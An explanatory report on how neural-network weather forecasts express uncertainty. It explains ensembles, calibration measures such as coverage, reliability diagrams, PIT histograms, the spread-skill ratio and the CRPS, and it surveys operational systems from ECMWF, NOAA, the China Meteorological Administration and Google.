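# Reliability of neural-network weather and climate forecasts: whether their uncertainty can be trusted for decisions

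## How neural networks forecast weather and climate, and what their uncertainty means

A weather forecast estimates the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. Since the 1950s, national weather services have made forecasts mainly with computer simulations, which divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture for every box, advancing a few minutes of simulated time per step. In the 2020s, neural networks caught up with these simulations. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and it can learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, without anyone writing the physics into it. On many measures, neural networks now beat the simulations, and they need far less computing power to run.

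Users need a forecast to be accurate, but they also need to know how uncertain it is. For example, a fruit grower may have to decide whether to protect the blossom when tonight's forecast is 2 °C. If the forecast is good to within half a degree, the grower can leave the blossom unprotected. If it could be off by four degrees, frost is a real possibility.

### Four tasks

Forecasters predict different things depending on the lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for. They therefore treat forecasts made days, weeks, seasons and decades ahead as separate tasks.

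A weather forecast predicts conditions at a particular place and hour, up to about two weeks ahead, and depends almost entirely on the current state of the atmosphere. The usual benchmark is the European weather centre, ECMWF. ECMWF (2025) listed its physics-based forecasts as running four times a day on a 9 km grid, out to 15 days. They are easy to check because the actual weather is known within days, and a year provides well over a thousand cases.

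The details of today's weather matter little to a forecast several weeks ahead. The remaining skill comes from slower influences, such as soil moisture, winds in the stratosphere, and a band of tropical storms that circles the globe in one to two months. A useful forecast at this range predicts whether a whole week will be warmer or wetter than usual. ECMWF's version ran once a day and extended to 46 days, on a coarser 36 km grid.

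Seasonal forecasts rely on the ocean, above all on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They predict shifts in the odds, such as a mild winter being somewhat more likely than a cold one. ECMWF issued seasonal forecasts once a month for the next seven months, and four times a year for the next thirteen months. Thirty years of records contain only thirty winters, so a seasonal system's probabilities are much harder to check than those of a daily system.

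Projections for the coming decades describe the statistics of future weather, such as how often a given town will pass 40 °C, under an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike weather forecasts, they do not depend on today's weather. Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, interviewed Doug McNeall, who leads work on data-driven climate modelling at the UK Met Office. McNeall called climate prediction "fundamentally different" from weather forecasting because it concerns climates outside the observational record. A network that learns from the past has no examples of such climates to learn from. McNeall prefers to have networks imitate or speed up existing physics-based climate models, which at least keeps the projections tied to physics.

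Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence about the others. Most of the impressive ones so far concern days ahead.

### Why one forecast is incomplete

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a recent short-range forecast to make one. The analysis is very good but always slightly wrong, because instruments have errors and are sparse over large parts of the globe.

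Small errors in the starting state of a weather forecast grow over time. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout that gave the numbers to three decimal places, although the machine had been carrying six. The rerun stayed close to the original at first, then drifted, and in the second simulated month the two had nothing in common. Small errors grow in the real atmosphere too, which is why scientists call it chaotic. After roughly two weeks, they have usually grown so large that a forecast holds no information about the weather on a particular day.

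Forecast errors grow faster in some weather than in others. Under a settled high-pressure system, forecasts from slightly different starting points stay similar. When a storm is about to form over the Atlantic, one may predict a gale and another a breeze. A fixed margin of error would be too wide for the settled weather and too narrow for the storm, so each forecast has to include its own estimate of uncertainty.

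Centres that use physics-based models estimate forecast uncertainty with ensembles, which ECMWF and the US weather service both began running in late 1992. An ensemble consists of dozens of simulations, called members, each run with small variations in the model and from a slightly altered version of the best available analysis of current conditions. If it rains in Lisbon on Saturday in 40 of 50 members, the forecast probability of rain is 80%.

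How far that 80% can be trusted depends on the alterations to the starting states. If they are too small, the members stay too similar and the ensemble misses outcomes that could well happen. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that ECMWF adds specially chosen disturbances, known as singular vectors, to its starting states because this makes the probabilities more reliable. Computing time is also a constraint, since fifty members require fifty simulations on a supercomputer. Neural networks help a great deal here because they need much less computation.

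### How a network steps the weather forward

Most weather networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. In training, the network receives the recorded state of the atmosphere at, say, noon on a day in March 1994, usually with the state six hours earlier as well, and estimates the state at 18:00. The training program measures the error against the recorded state at 18:00, slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it, and repeats the process with another date. ECMWF pre-trained the current version of its ensemble network on the years 1979 to 2022, using 300,000 rounds of 16 examples each. Those 4.8 million examples come from 44 years of weather, so the same storms and heatwaves appear many times.

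To make a real forecast, the centre feeds the latest analysis into the network, which predicts the weather six hours later. The centre then feeds that prediction back in as input and repeats the process. Sixty steps produce a 15-day forecast.

The error measure used in training strongly affects what a network forecasts. The first generation of these networks trained on squared error, which is the difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself and averaged. For example, today's weather might make it equally likely that a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on a town next Tuesday or miss it and leave it dry. A forecast of 20 mm has a squared error of zero half the time and 400 the other half, which averages 200. A forecast of 0 mm has the same average. A forecast of 10 mm has a squared error of 100 every time. So training on squared error pushes the network towards 10 mm, even though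 neither outcome would bring that amount of rain.

This holds in general. Write $x$ for today's weather, $Y$ for the uncertain outcome and $c$ for the forecast. Then

$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (E[Y \mid x]-c)^2$$

The variance does not depend on $c$, and the squared gap on the right is zero only when $c$ equals $E[Y \mid x]$. This is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes possible given today's weather.

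The conditional mean looks blurred on a map. If a deep low-pressure system could be in either of two places, the average of the two outcomes is a broad, shallow low stretched across both. Six hours ahead, the possible outcomes hardly differ, so the blurring is slight. But developers commonly train their networks across several steps as well, to keep errors from accumulating, and the blurring increases with each step because the possible outcomes differ more.

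Blurring can even help a forecast's scores. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the new version of ECMWF's single-forecast network produces somewhat less smooth fields and more realistic vertical air motion than the old one, but that these improvements did not translate directly into better scores.

The conditional mean also doesn't show how widely the outcomes could vary, which is a more serious problem for uncertainty than the loss of detail. The network in the rain example predicts 10 mm whether the possible outcomes are 0 and 20 mm or 9 and 11 mm. Running the network from 50 slightly different starting states, as is done with physics-based models, only partly solves this. Each run has already averaged over much of what could happen, so the runs are too similar. Lang and Magnusson note that this smoothing reduces the spread between runs and can make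 the forecast probabilities inaccurate.

Newer networks therefore have a different target. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as learning the whole distribution of future weather, given the recent past. The network injects random noise to produce ensemble members, each meant to be one plausible future in which storms are not smoothed out.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

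Coverage, the share of observations that fall inside their forecast intervals, helps show whether a forecast's probabilities can be trusted. For example, a system might forecast the noon temperature in one town on 100 different days, each time with a 90% interval, such as 14 to 19 °C on one day and 11 to 15 °C on another. If about 90 of the observed temperatures fall inside their intervals, the intervals are about as reliable as stated. If only 60 do, the forecasts are overconfident, and if all 100 do, the intervals are probably wider than necessary. The count also varies by chance, so anything from about 84 to 96 would be unremarkable for 100 independent forecasts from a perfect system.

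A forecasting system is calibrated if, for every probability it issues, events happen about that often. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A single observation outside a 90% interval does not show that the system is miscalibrated, because about one in ten observations should fall outside such intervals.

A system can pass this test and still be nearly useless. Suppose noon temperatures in the town in April vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A forecaster who ignores current conditions can issue the same interval every day, the average plus or minus 6.6 °C, and about 90 in 100 observations will fall inside it. (In a warming climate, the long-term average needs updating, or coverage will fall.) This forecast is calibrated, but its interval is about 13 °C wide and stays the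 same whether or not a cold front is due. It lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

Now suppose a network's central estimate for the same town has errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correct 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.5 °C. If the network instead gives plus or minus 0.5 °C, only about 26 observations in 100 will fall inside. An average error score would rank this network well above a forecaster who always gives the long-term average, but it would not show that the intervals are far too narrow. A grower who relied on them to rule out frost could lose blossom.

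Sharpness is a virtue only once calibration is in place. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharpest is the most useful.

### Who runs these systems now

ECMWF has run AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its neural-network Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, operationally since 1 July 2025, and moved to a second version on 12 May 2026. The system makes 15-day forecasts four times a day on a grid of about 31 km, with 50 members and a control run. ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble and describes the two as complementary.

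Lang and Magnusson compared the first version of AIFS ENS with the physics ensemble and found improvements of up to 25%, mostly well above the ground, while the physics ensemble was still better for wind at 10 metres. They also found AIFS ENS over-dispersed for a range of upper-air variables, meaning its members' spread was larger than the typical error of their average. They think this is probably because AIFS ENS starts from the same altered states as the physics ensemble. AIFS ENS has smaller errors, so it may need smaller alterations.

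The network also depends on the physics system for its starting point, called the analysis. In 2026, ECMWF was about to upgrade its physics model, which would also change the analysis. When Clare and colleagues started the existing AIFS from the new analysis, errors in 2-metre temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS further on data from the new system and introduced it on the same day as the upgraded physics model.

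In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three forecasting systems that use neural networks into operation on 17 December 2025. The first makes single forecasts with a Google DeepMind network that NOAA fine-tuned, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The second is a 31-member ensemble. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it needs 9% of the computing power of NOAA's physics ensemble and, in early results, stays skilful 18 to 24 hours further ahead. The third combines the members of both ensembles, 62 in all, and in initial tests it consistently beat either ensemble alone, apparently because each contributes something the other lacks.

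The China Meteorological Administration has separate networks for the next few hours (Fenglei), the medium range (Fengqing) and weeks to seasons (Fengshun), all upgraded in December 2025 (CGTN, 2025). Fengqing is in operational use. In *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"*, Li, Gong and Cao (2026) found that its temperature errors over China and the surrounding region in 2024 were up to 37.66% lower than those of ECMWF's physics model. It also systematically made typhoons too weak, and its longer-range forecasts varied less than they should, as one would expect from smoothing. They evaluated accuracy and bias but did not test stated probabilities.

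The UK Met Office is more cautious. It runs FastNet, a neural network for global forecasts that it developed with the Alan Turing Institute, in near real time and publishes a daily picture of the output. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes this as a non-operational trial that is "not to be used commercially or as a decision-making aid".

Google's neural-network forecasts reach the largest public. WeatherNext 3, launched on 3 September 2026, supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini app. It produces 64 members for 15 days ahead and starts a new forecast every hour. (Google had retired the forecast datasets of two older networks, GenCast and GraphCast, on 29 July, though both still appear in much of the research.) Rasp and colleagues describe a problem with WeatherNext 3's uncertainty. During training, the network learns to match its spread to its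 errors on the training years, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. This would make the ensemble overconfident, so they added a mechanism that widens the spread when the network is in use. Google's launch page, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), refers readers to their national weather service for official forecasts and severe weather warnings.

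## How calibration is measured

The extra spread in WeatherNext 3 is meant to correct overconfidence. A single outcome can't show whether it does, so every measure of calibration pools many forecasts. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when they are pooled.

### Interval coverage

Coverage is the simplest measure. For $T$ forecasts, each with an interval from $l_t$ to $u_t$ and an observation $y_t$,

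$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{l_t \le y_t \le u_t\}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the observation falls inside the interval and 0 if it doesn't. For a 90% interval from an ensemble, $l_t$ and $u_t$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the members.

Good coverage at one level does not guarantee it at another. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) compared several ways of generating 39-member ensembles. One of them came closer to 90% coverage than two of its rivals, yet its 50% intervals contained 76.4% of the observations. To check all levels together, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a calibration error. For each of several probabilities $p_j$, they count the share $\hat p_j$ of observations that fall at or below the forecast's $p_j$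 quantile, and add up the squared gaps, with weights $w_j$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{j} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2$$

Coverage also doesn't show which side the misses are on. Suppose a fruit grower uses central 90% intervals for overnight low temperatures, and the actual low falls outside them 10% of the time, always on the cold side. Coverage is exactly 90%, as it should be, but nights colder than the interval occur twice as often as the 5% the forecast implies.

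Coverage also does not measure how wide the intervals are. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), wind-speed intervals that should have covered 96% of observations covered 59%, with an average width of 2.4 m/s. Most of the corrected forecasts covered 94% to 96% of observations, but their intervals were 5.6 to 6.0 m/s wide.

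### The reliability diagram

Many users care about a single event, such as the temperature falling below 0 °C. To draw a reliability diagram for frost, the analyst groups the forecasts by the probability they gave and works out how often frost followed in each group:

$$\bar o_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t:\,p_t = p_k} o_t$$

Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts that gave frost a probability of $p_k$, and let $o_t$ be 1 if frost occurred and 0 if not. The observed frequency $\bar o_k$ is the average of $o_t$ over those $n_k$ forecasts. A reliability diagram plots $\bar o_k$ against $p_k$, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. If frost occurs after 75% of the forecasts that gave it a 90% probability and 25% of those that gave it 10%, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and the system is overconfident.

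A reliability diagram is a stricter test than coverage because it checks each stated probability separately. Each diagram covers only one event, however, so reliable frost probabilities are no evidence that heat probabilities are reliable. Because some probabilities are rarely forecast, analysts usually merge neighbouring ones into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* by fitting the non-decreasing curve closest to the data.

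Small ensembles distort the diagram too. If the true chance of frost is 90%, all ten members of an ensemble will show frost about a third of the time, and the forecast will be 100%. Even a perfect small ensemble therefore looks overconfident.

"Reliability diagram" can also mean a plot of target coverage against achieved coverage, as in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026). This plot shows interval coverage at many levels and does not group forecasts by stated probability.

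### Rank and PIT histograms

A rank histogram shows how often each possible number of ensemble members falls below the observation. With $M$ members, that number runs from 0 to $M$. If the observation behaves like another member, all $M+1$ values are equally likely, and the histogram is flat over many forecasts. A 50-member ensemble has 51 bins, each of which should hold about 2% of cases.

If the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps identify the fault. When the members are too close together, the observation often falls outside all of them, and the histogram is U-shaped. Members that are too spread out produce a dome, and a forecast that is usually too cold or too warm produces a slope.

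Some systems issue a full distribution $F$ instead of a list of members. The equivalent quantity is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is $F(y)$, the probability the forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred. If the forecast gave an 80% chance of 12 °C or less and the temperature was exactly 12 °C, the PIT is 0.8. Rain needs a small adjustment because the forecast can give a nonzero probability to exactly zero rain. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, draw the PIT at random in such cases, so a dry day with a 70% forecast chance of no rain gets a number between 0 and 0.7. They note that for continuous quantities a flat PIT histogram implies correct coverage for every interval between two quantiles.

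The PIT histogram can distinguish faults that produce similar calibration errors. *TORNADO* (Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks on a simulated turbulent flow. Two had calibration errors of 0.095 and 0.106, but the histogram was U-shaped for one, whose ensemble needed more spread, and bell-shaped for the other, whose ensemble needed less.

Bad forecasts can still produce a flat PIT histogram. In an example that Gneiting and Resin discuss, the true distribution each day is a bell curve. The forecaster issues an equal blend of that curve and a copy shifted upwards or downwards, depending on that day's coin toss. Every forecast is wrong, but the two kinds of error offset each other, so the histogram is exactly flat.

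### The spread-skill ratio

The spread-skill ratio compares how far apart the members are with how wrong their average is. Write $\bar x_t$ for the ensemble mean and $s_t^2$ for the variance of the members (with $M-1$ in the denominator). Then

$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t s_t^2}{\sum_t (\bar x_t - y_t)^2}}$$

The first factor corrects for the chance error in the mean of a limited number of members. It changes the ratio by 1% for 50 members and 3% for 16. A ratio below 1 normally means that the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 normally means that it is too spread out.

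The formula averages variances before comparing them with errors, so it can give a perfect result for an ensemble whose spread is wrong everywhere. Suppose the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C at each of two places, but the forecast variance is 0.25 °C² at one and 1.75 °C² at the other. The average variance and the average squared error are both 1 °C², so the ratio is exactly 1.

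A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. With a variance of 0.25 that is ±0.82 °C, which covers 59% of the observations. With a variance of 1.75 it is ±2.18 °C, which covers 97%. Coverage across the two places together is 78% rather than 90%, so in this case even pooled coverage reveals a problem that does not show up in the ratio.

Other errors can cancel as well. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, worked out the expected difference between squared spread and squared error at a single place, after the correction for ensemble size:

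$$E[\text{spread}^2 - \text{error}^2] = -(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta\Sigma$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the average bias. $\Delta\sigma^2$ is a member's variance over the whole set of forecasts minus the variance of the real weather. $\Delta\Sigma$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the sum is also zero when nonzero terms cancel.

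Forecasting centres tune their ensembles on this comparison, which can make the forecasts worse. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's cases, the members vary twice as much around normal as the real weather does. If real temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C over the season, the members have one of 2 °C. The members' correlation with each other and their correlation with the truth are both 0.9. The spread is then 0.63 °C and the error is 1 °C, a ratio of 0.63. The rank histogram is U-shaped, so the standard advice is to add spread.

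The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal. This lowers both spread and error to 0.32 °C, so the ensemble is calibrated with less spread than before. Adding random noise to the members instead also brings the ratio of spread to error to 1 and flattens the rank histogram, but it leaves the error about three times as large as necessary.

Dirkson and Buehner found a similar balance in a real system, the 20-member ensemble of Environment and Climate Change Canada. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature several hundred metres above the ground for two summer months. Over the southeastern United States, after they removed the average bias, spread matched error and the rank histogram was roughly flat. But the reliability diagram showed that the ensemble overestimated the probability of the hottest 5% of temperatures. They recommend reporting the bias, the excess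 variance and the difference between the two correlations separately, which seems sensible because each needs a different correction.

A ratio near 1 can be misleading in two other ways. First, errors in the observations inflate the denominator. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) points out that a ratio of exactly 1 therefore means slightly too much spread, and that few studies correct for this because the size of the observation error is usually unknown. Second, the ratio can improve as a forecast gets worse. Mifsut Benet and colleagues describe a network that started with too much spread and whose ratio approached 1 at longer lead times only because its errors had grown.

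### The CRPS and its three parts

The measures so far compare probabilities with frequencies. Scores rate each forecast against its outcome. The simplest, the Brier score, applies to a yes-or-no event and is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$E[(p-o)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Lower scores are better. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by setting $p$ equal to $q$. The second term is smallest when $q$ is near 0 or 1, as it is for a forecaster who can tell frosty nights from mild ones in advance. The score therefore rewards both calibration and sharpness.

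The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same for a quantity such as temperature. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold $z$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

For an ensemble, the integral equals

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble forecast is the average distance from the members to the observation, minus half the average distance between members. It has the same units as the forecast, and for a single member it equals the absolute error.

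Analysts split the average CRPS into three parts:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the long-term distribution of the observations, so it depends only on the weather. Resolution is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if they were perfectly recalibrated. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero for a calibrated forecast, so despite the name, a low value is good.

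In the town from the previous section, April noon temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C. The network's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, but its 90% interval is only ±0.5 °C. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation $s$ and errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average CRPS is $\sqrt{2(s^2+\sigma^2)/\pi} - s/\sqrt{\pi}$. If the network's errors are unrelated to its forecast temperature, the split is as follows.

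| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Reliability (°C) | Resolution (°C) | Uncertainty (°C) | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term distribution | 90% | 0 | 0 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Network, interval ±0.5 °C | 26% | 0.20 | 1.41 | 2.26 | 1.05 |
| Network, interval ±2.5 °C | 90% | 0 | 1.41 | 2.26 | 0.85 |

Widening the network's interval to the correct size improves its CRPS, as expected with a proper score. But even the badly overconfident network has less than half the CRPS of the perfectly calibrated long-term forecast, because it has far more resolution. So a better CRPS is evidence of a better forecast overall, but doesn't prove better calibration.

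A network can have a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than another and still be worse calibrated. When Mifsut Benet and colleagues tested networks on a standard equation for fluid flow, the one with the best CRPS scored 5% better than their own but had four times the calibration error. Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tested networks trained this way to imitate physical simulations. Averaged over all lead times, their 90% intervals covered between 43% and 87% of outcomes, depending on the system.

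Publishing the reliability part alongside the CRPS helps, but methods of calculating it differ because analysts have to estimate from limited data what perfect recalibration would achieve. The usual method for ensembles, which the meteorologist Hans Hersbach published in 2000, is closely related to the rank histogram. It can give a negative resolution, and Dirkson and Buehner found its reliability part close to zero for the same faulty ensembles that passed the spread-skill test. Arnold and colleagues applied several methods to one-day rain forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from a 52-member ensemble with a CRPS of 0.75. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gave a reliability of 0.08, two others gave 0.16 and 0.18, and their own gave 0.34. Miscalibration therefore accounts for between a tenth and nearly half of the score depending on the method, so reliability figures from papers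 that use different methods aren't comparable.

### The effect of ensemble size

An ensemble can fail a coverage test because it has few members, even if it is perfect. The observation is equally likely to fall in any of the $M+1$ gaps around the sorted members (counting the two open ends), so an interval from the $j$-th member to the $k$-th has an expected coverage of

$$\frac{k-j}{M+1}$$

With 39 members, the interval from the 2nd to the 38th covers exactly 36/40, or 90%. For most ensemble sizes, no pair of members gives exactly 90%, so the software has to interpolate between members. The most common rule, the default in the Python library NumPy, puts the quantile for probability $p$ at position $1+(M-1)p$ in the sorted list. For 25 members, the 5th and 95th percentiles are at positions 2.2 and 23.8, and the expected coverage is about 21.6/26, or 83%.

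The Weibull plotting position removes this shortfall. It puts the $p$ quantile at position $p(M+1)$ among the sorted members. With 25 members, the 5% and 95% quantiles fall at positions 1.3 and 24.7, so the interval between them has a coverage of 23.4/26, or 90%.

| Members in a perfect ensemble | Full range of members | 90% interval, common rule | 90% interval, Weibull rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88% | 79% | not possible |
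| 25 | 92% | 83% | 90% |
| 51 | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 90% |

The interpolated figures are exact when the forecast distribution is flat and slightly higher for a bell curve. A band that stays within the range of the members needs at least 19 of them to reach 90% coverage. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) used 16 members and therefore uses its coverage figures to compare versions of the system, not to test calibration. An experiment in another field confirms the arithmetic. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) split 40 draws from the same network into random halves, and nominal 90% bands built from 20 draws contained about 82% of the other 20.

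Asch and colleagues interpolated linearly between 25 members for AIFS ENS, 51 for NeuralGCM (a Google system that combines physics equations with a network) and 52 or 56 for GenCast. If they used the common interpolation rule, 90% intervals from a perfectly calibrated AIFS ENS would have fallen about seven percentage points short of 90% coverage, and those from a perfectly calibrated GenCast about three. Only a shortfall beyond these amounts would then be the networks' own error.

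Adding members to an ensemble does not correct a miscalibrated forecast. *PathFM* (2026), a network for general time series, gained 4 percentage points of coverage on its 80% intervals when it went from 32 samples to 1,024. A perfect ensemble would gain about as much, because intervals taken from sample percentiles are too narrow when there are few samples. But even with 512 samples, *PathFM*'s 90% intervals covered only 86.5% of outcomes, and the percentile rule explains less than half a point of that 3.5-point shortfall.

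The CRPS also depends on ensemble size. The expected score of a perfect ensemble with $M$ members is $1+1/M$ times that of the full distribution it samples, or 4% higher for 25 members. The fair CRPS removes this penalty by replacing $2M^2$ in the formula with $2M(M-1)$. Comparisons between ensembles of different sizes should use it.

### Calibration on average and in each situation

A forecaster could have 90% coverage over a year with 99% coverage in summer and 81% in winter. Users who make decisions in winter need forecasts that are calibrated in winter, and the same applies to regions, lead times and types of weather.

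Gneiting and Resin rank calibration requirements by strength. A flat PIT histogram is among the weakest. Near the top is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have that distribution. In principle this rules out the coin-toss forecaster, but it is nearly impossible to check because a weather system almost never issues the same distribution twice. Auto-calibration also isn't enough for every purpose. A forecaster who always issues the long-term distribution is auto-calibrated, but the forecast intervals are unreliable on days when a cold front arrives. Only a forecaster who can tell types of weather apart in advance can be calibrated in each type, so requiring this also requires sharpness.

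The practical approach is to divide the forecasts into groups and calculate coverage or a histogram for each. Coverage can differ widely between groups. In the wind-speed study, one correction method had 94% coverage at locations with observations but only 82% at locations without them. For one of the physical systems in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, the 90% intervals fell short of 90% coverage by 17 percentage points at the first lead time and 53 at the last. Asch and colleagues found that GenCast's temperature coverage was better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's was better over land. A global average would conceal these differences.

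Dividing the data leaves fewer cases for judging calibration. One winter of daily forecasts for one place gives about 90 cases, and a perfectly calibrated 90% interval could easily miss anywhere from four to fifteen of them. The range is wider still if errors persist from one day to the next. Analysts can pool neighbouring places to get more cases, but neighbours share the same weather, so a thousand grid points provide much less evidence than a thousand independent forecasts.

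The groups must also depend only on what was known when the forecast was issued. If an analyst selects the days when the temperature exceeded the forecast's 95th percentile, the 90% interval will have zero coverage on those days, however good the forecast is. Selecting days when the weather turned out to be extreme also lowers coverage, but less severely.

### Whole maps and several variables

All the measures so far check one quantity at one place, even when they average the results over the globe. Shuffling the member numbers of a calibrated ensemble separately at every grid point could give member 7 Lisbon's weather from one simulation and Porto's from another. This would not change the coverage, rank histogram, spread-skill ratio or CRPS, but the maps would be nonsense, with storms scattered in fragments.

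A forecast can be calibrated at every site and still be poorly calibrated for the total across sites. Suppose a grid operator has ten wind farms whose forecast errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 between any two farms. An ensemble that treats the errors as independent can be calibrated at each farm, but the true variance of the total is 5.5 times the forecast variance, and the 90% interval covers only about 52% of outcomes. The same problem arises between variables, for example when wildfire risk depends on heat, dry air and wind together.

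Correcting a forecast separately for each place, variable and lead time can create this fault, as Asch and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

One measure that does react to these links is the energy score, which extends the CRPS to a whole list of values:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert x_i - y\rVert - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

Each $x_i$ is now an entire map or set of variables, and the double bars mean the overall distance between two of them. This is the fair version of the score. Like the CRPS, it combines accuracy and spread, so it helps to look at its two terms separately. In *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion*, most of one method's advantage came from greater distances between its members, and those members were only slightly closer to the observations than the other method's. When variables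 have different units, the analyst has to choose how to scale them, and that choice affects the ranking.

A user who needs a particular total can check its calibration more directly. The grid operator can add up the ten farms' power within each member, treat the sums as an ensemble forecast of total power, and measure its coverage.

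## How a network produces a range of outcomes

Forecasting centres that run physics-based models produce an ensemble by altering the starting state and varying the model. Developers of neural networks have more methods to choose from. Each method represents a different part of the uncertainty, so the choice largely determines whether the ensemble's spread is right.

### Three sources of uncertainty

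A forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature in a town can be wrong for three reasons. The first is uncertainty in the starting state. For example, the analysis may have put a cold front 50 km too far west. The second is uncertainty in the model. Many different networks fit the few decades of past weather about equally well, so the one used may have learned the wrong response to such a front. The third is uncertainty in the weather itself, which would remain even with a perfect network. A map with 30 km boxes doesn't show individual clouds, so the same map can lead to different weather.

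Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), who introduced Google's network FGN in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, call uncertainty from the model epistemic and uncertainty from the weather aleatoric. Uncertainty from errors in the starting state can count partly as aleatoric, because a network receives only the analysis, which is an estimate of that state. If the network learns the range of outcomes that followed similar past analyses, that range already includes some of the effect of analysis errors.

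Let $x$ be the starting map and $w$ a network picked at random from those that fit the past well. The total variance of the outcome $Y$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = E_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(E[Y \mid x, w]\big)$$

The first term is the variance of the weather that each network predicts, averaged over the networks. The second is the variance of the networks' average predictions, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose each network predicts a standard deviation of 2 °C and their central forecasts differ by a standard deviation of 1 °C. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{4+1}$, or about 2.2 °C. An ensemble that captures only the disagreement has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and its 90% intervals cover about 54% of outcomes.

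### Predicting the distribution directly

The simplest method has the network output two numbers for each place instead of one: a centre $m$ and a width $s$ for a bell curve. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the curve gave to the outcome $y$. Without its constant, that is

$$\ln s + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

The second part of the loss is large when the width is too small, and the first part is large when the width is too large. The average loss is lowest when $s^2$ equals the mean squared error. If errors are typically 1.5 °C, a width of 1.5 °C gives an average loss of 0.91, while an overconfident width of 0.5 °C gives 3.81.

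This takes only one run of the network, but its developers have to choose the shape of the probability curve. A bell curve gives some probability to negative rainfall, so Asch and colleagues fitted a skewed distribution that can also give a positive probability to exactly zero rain.

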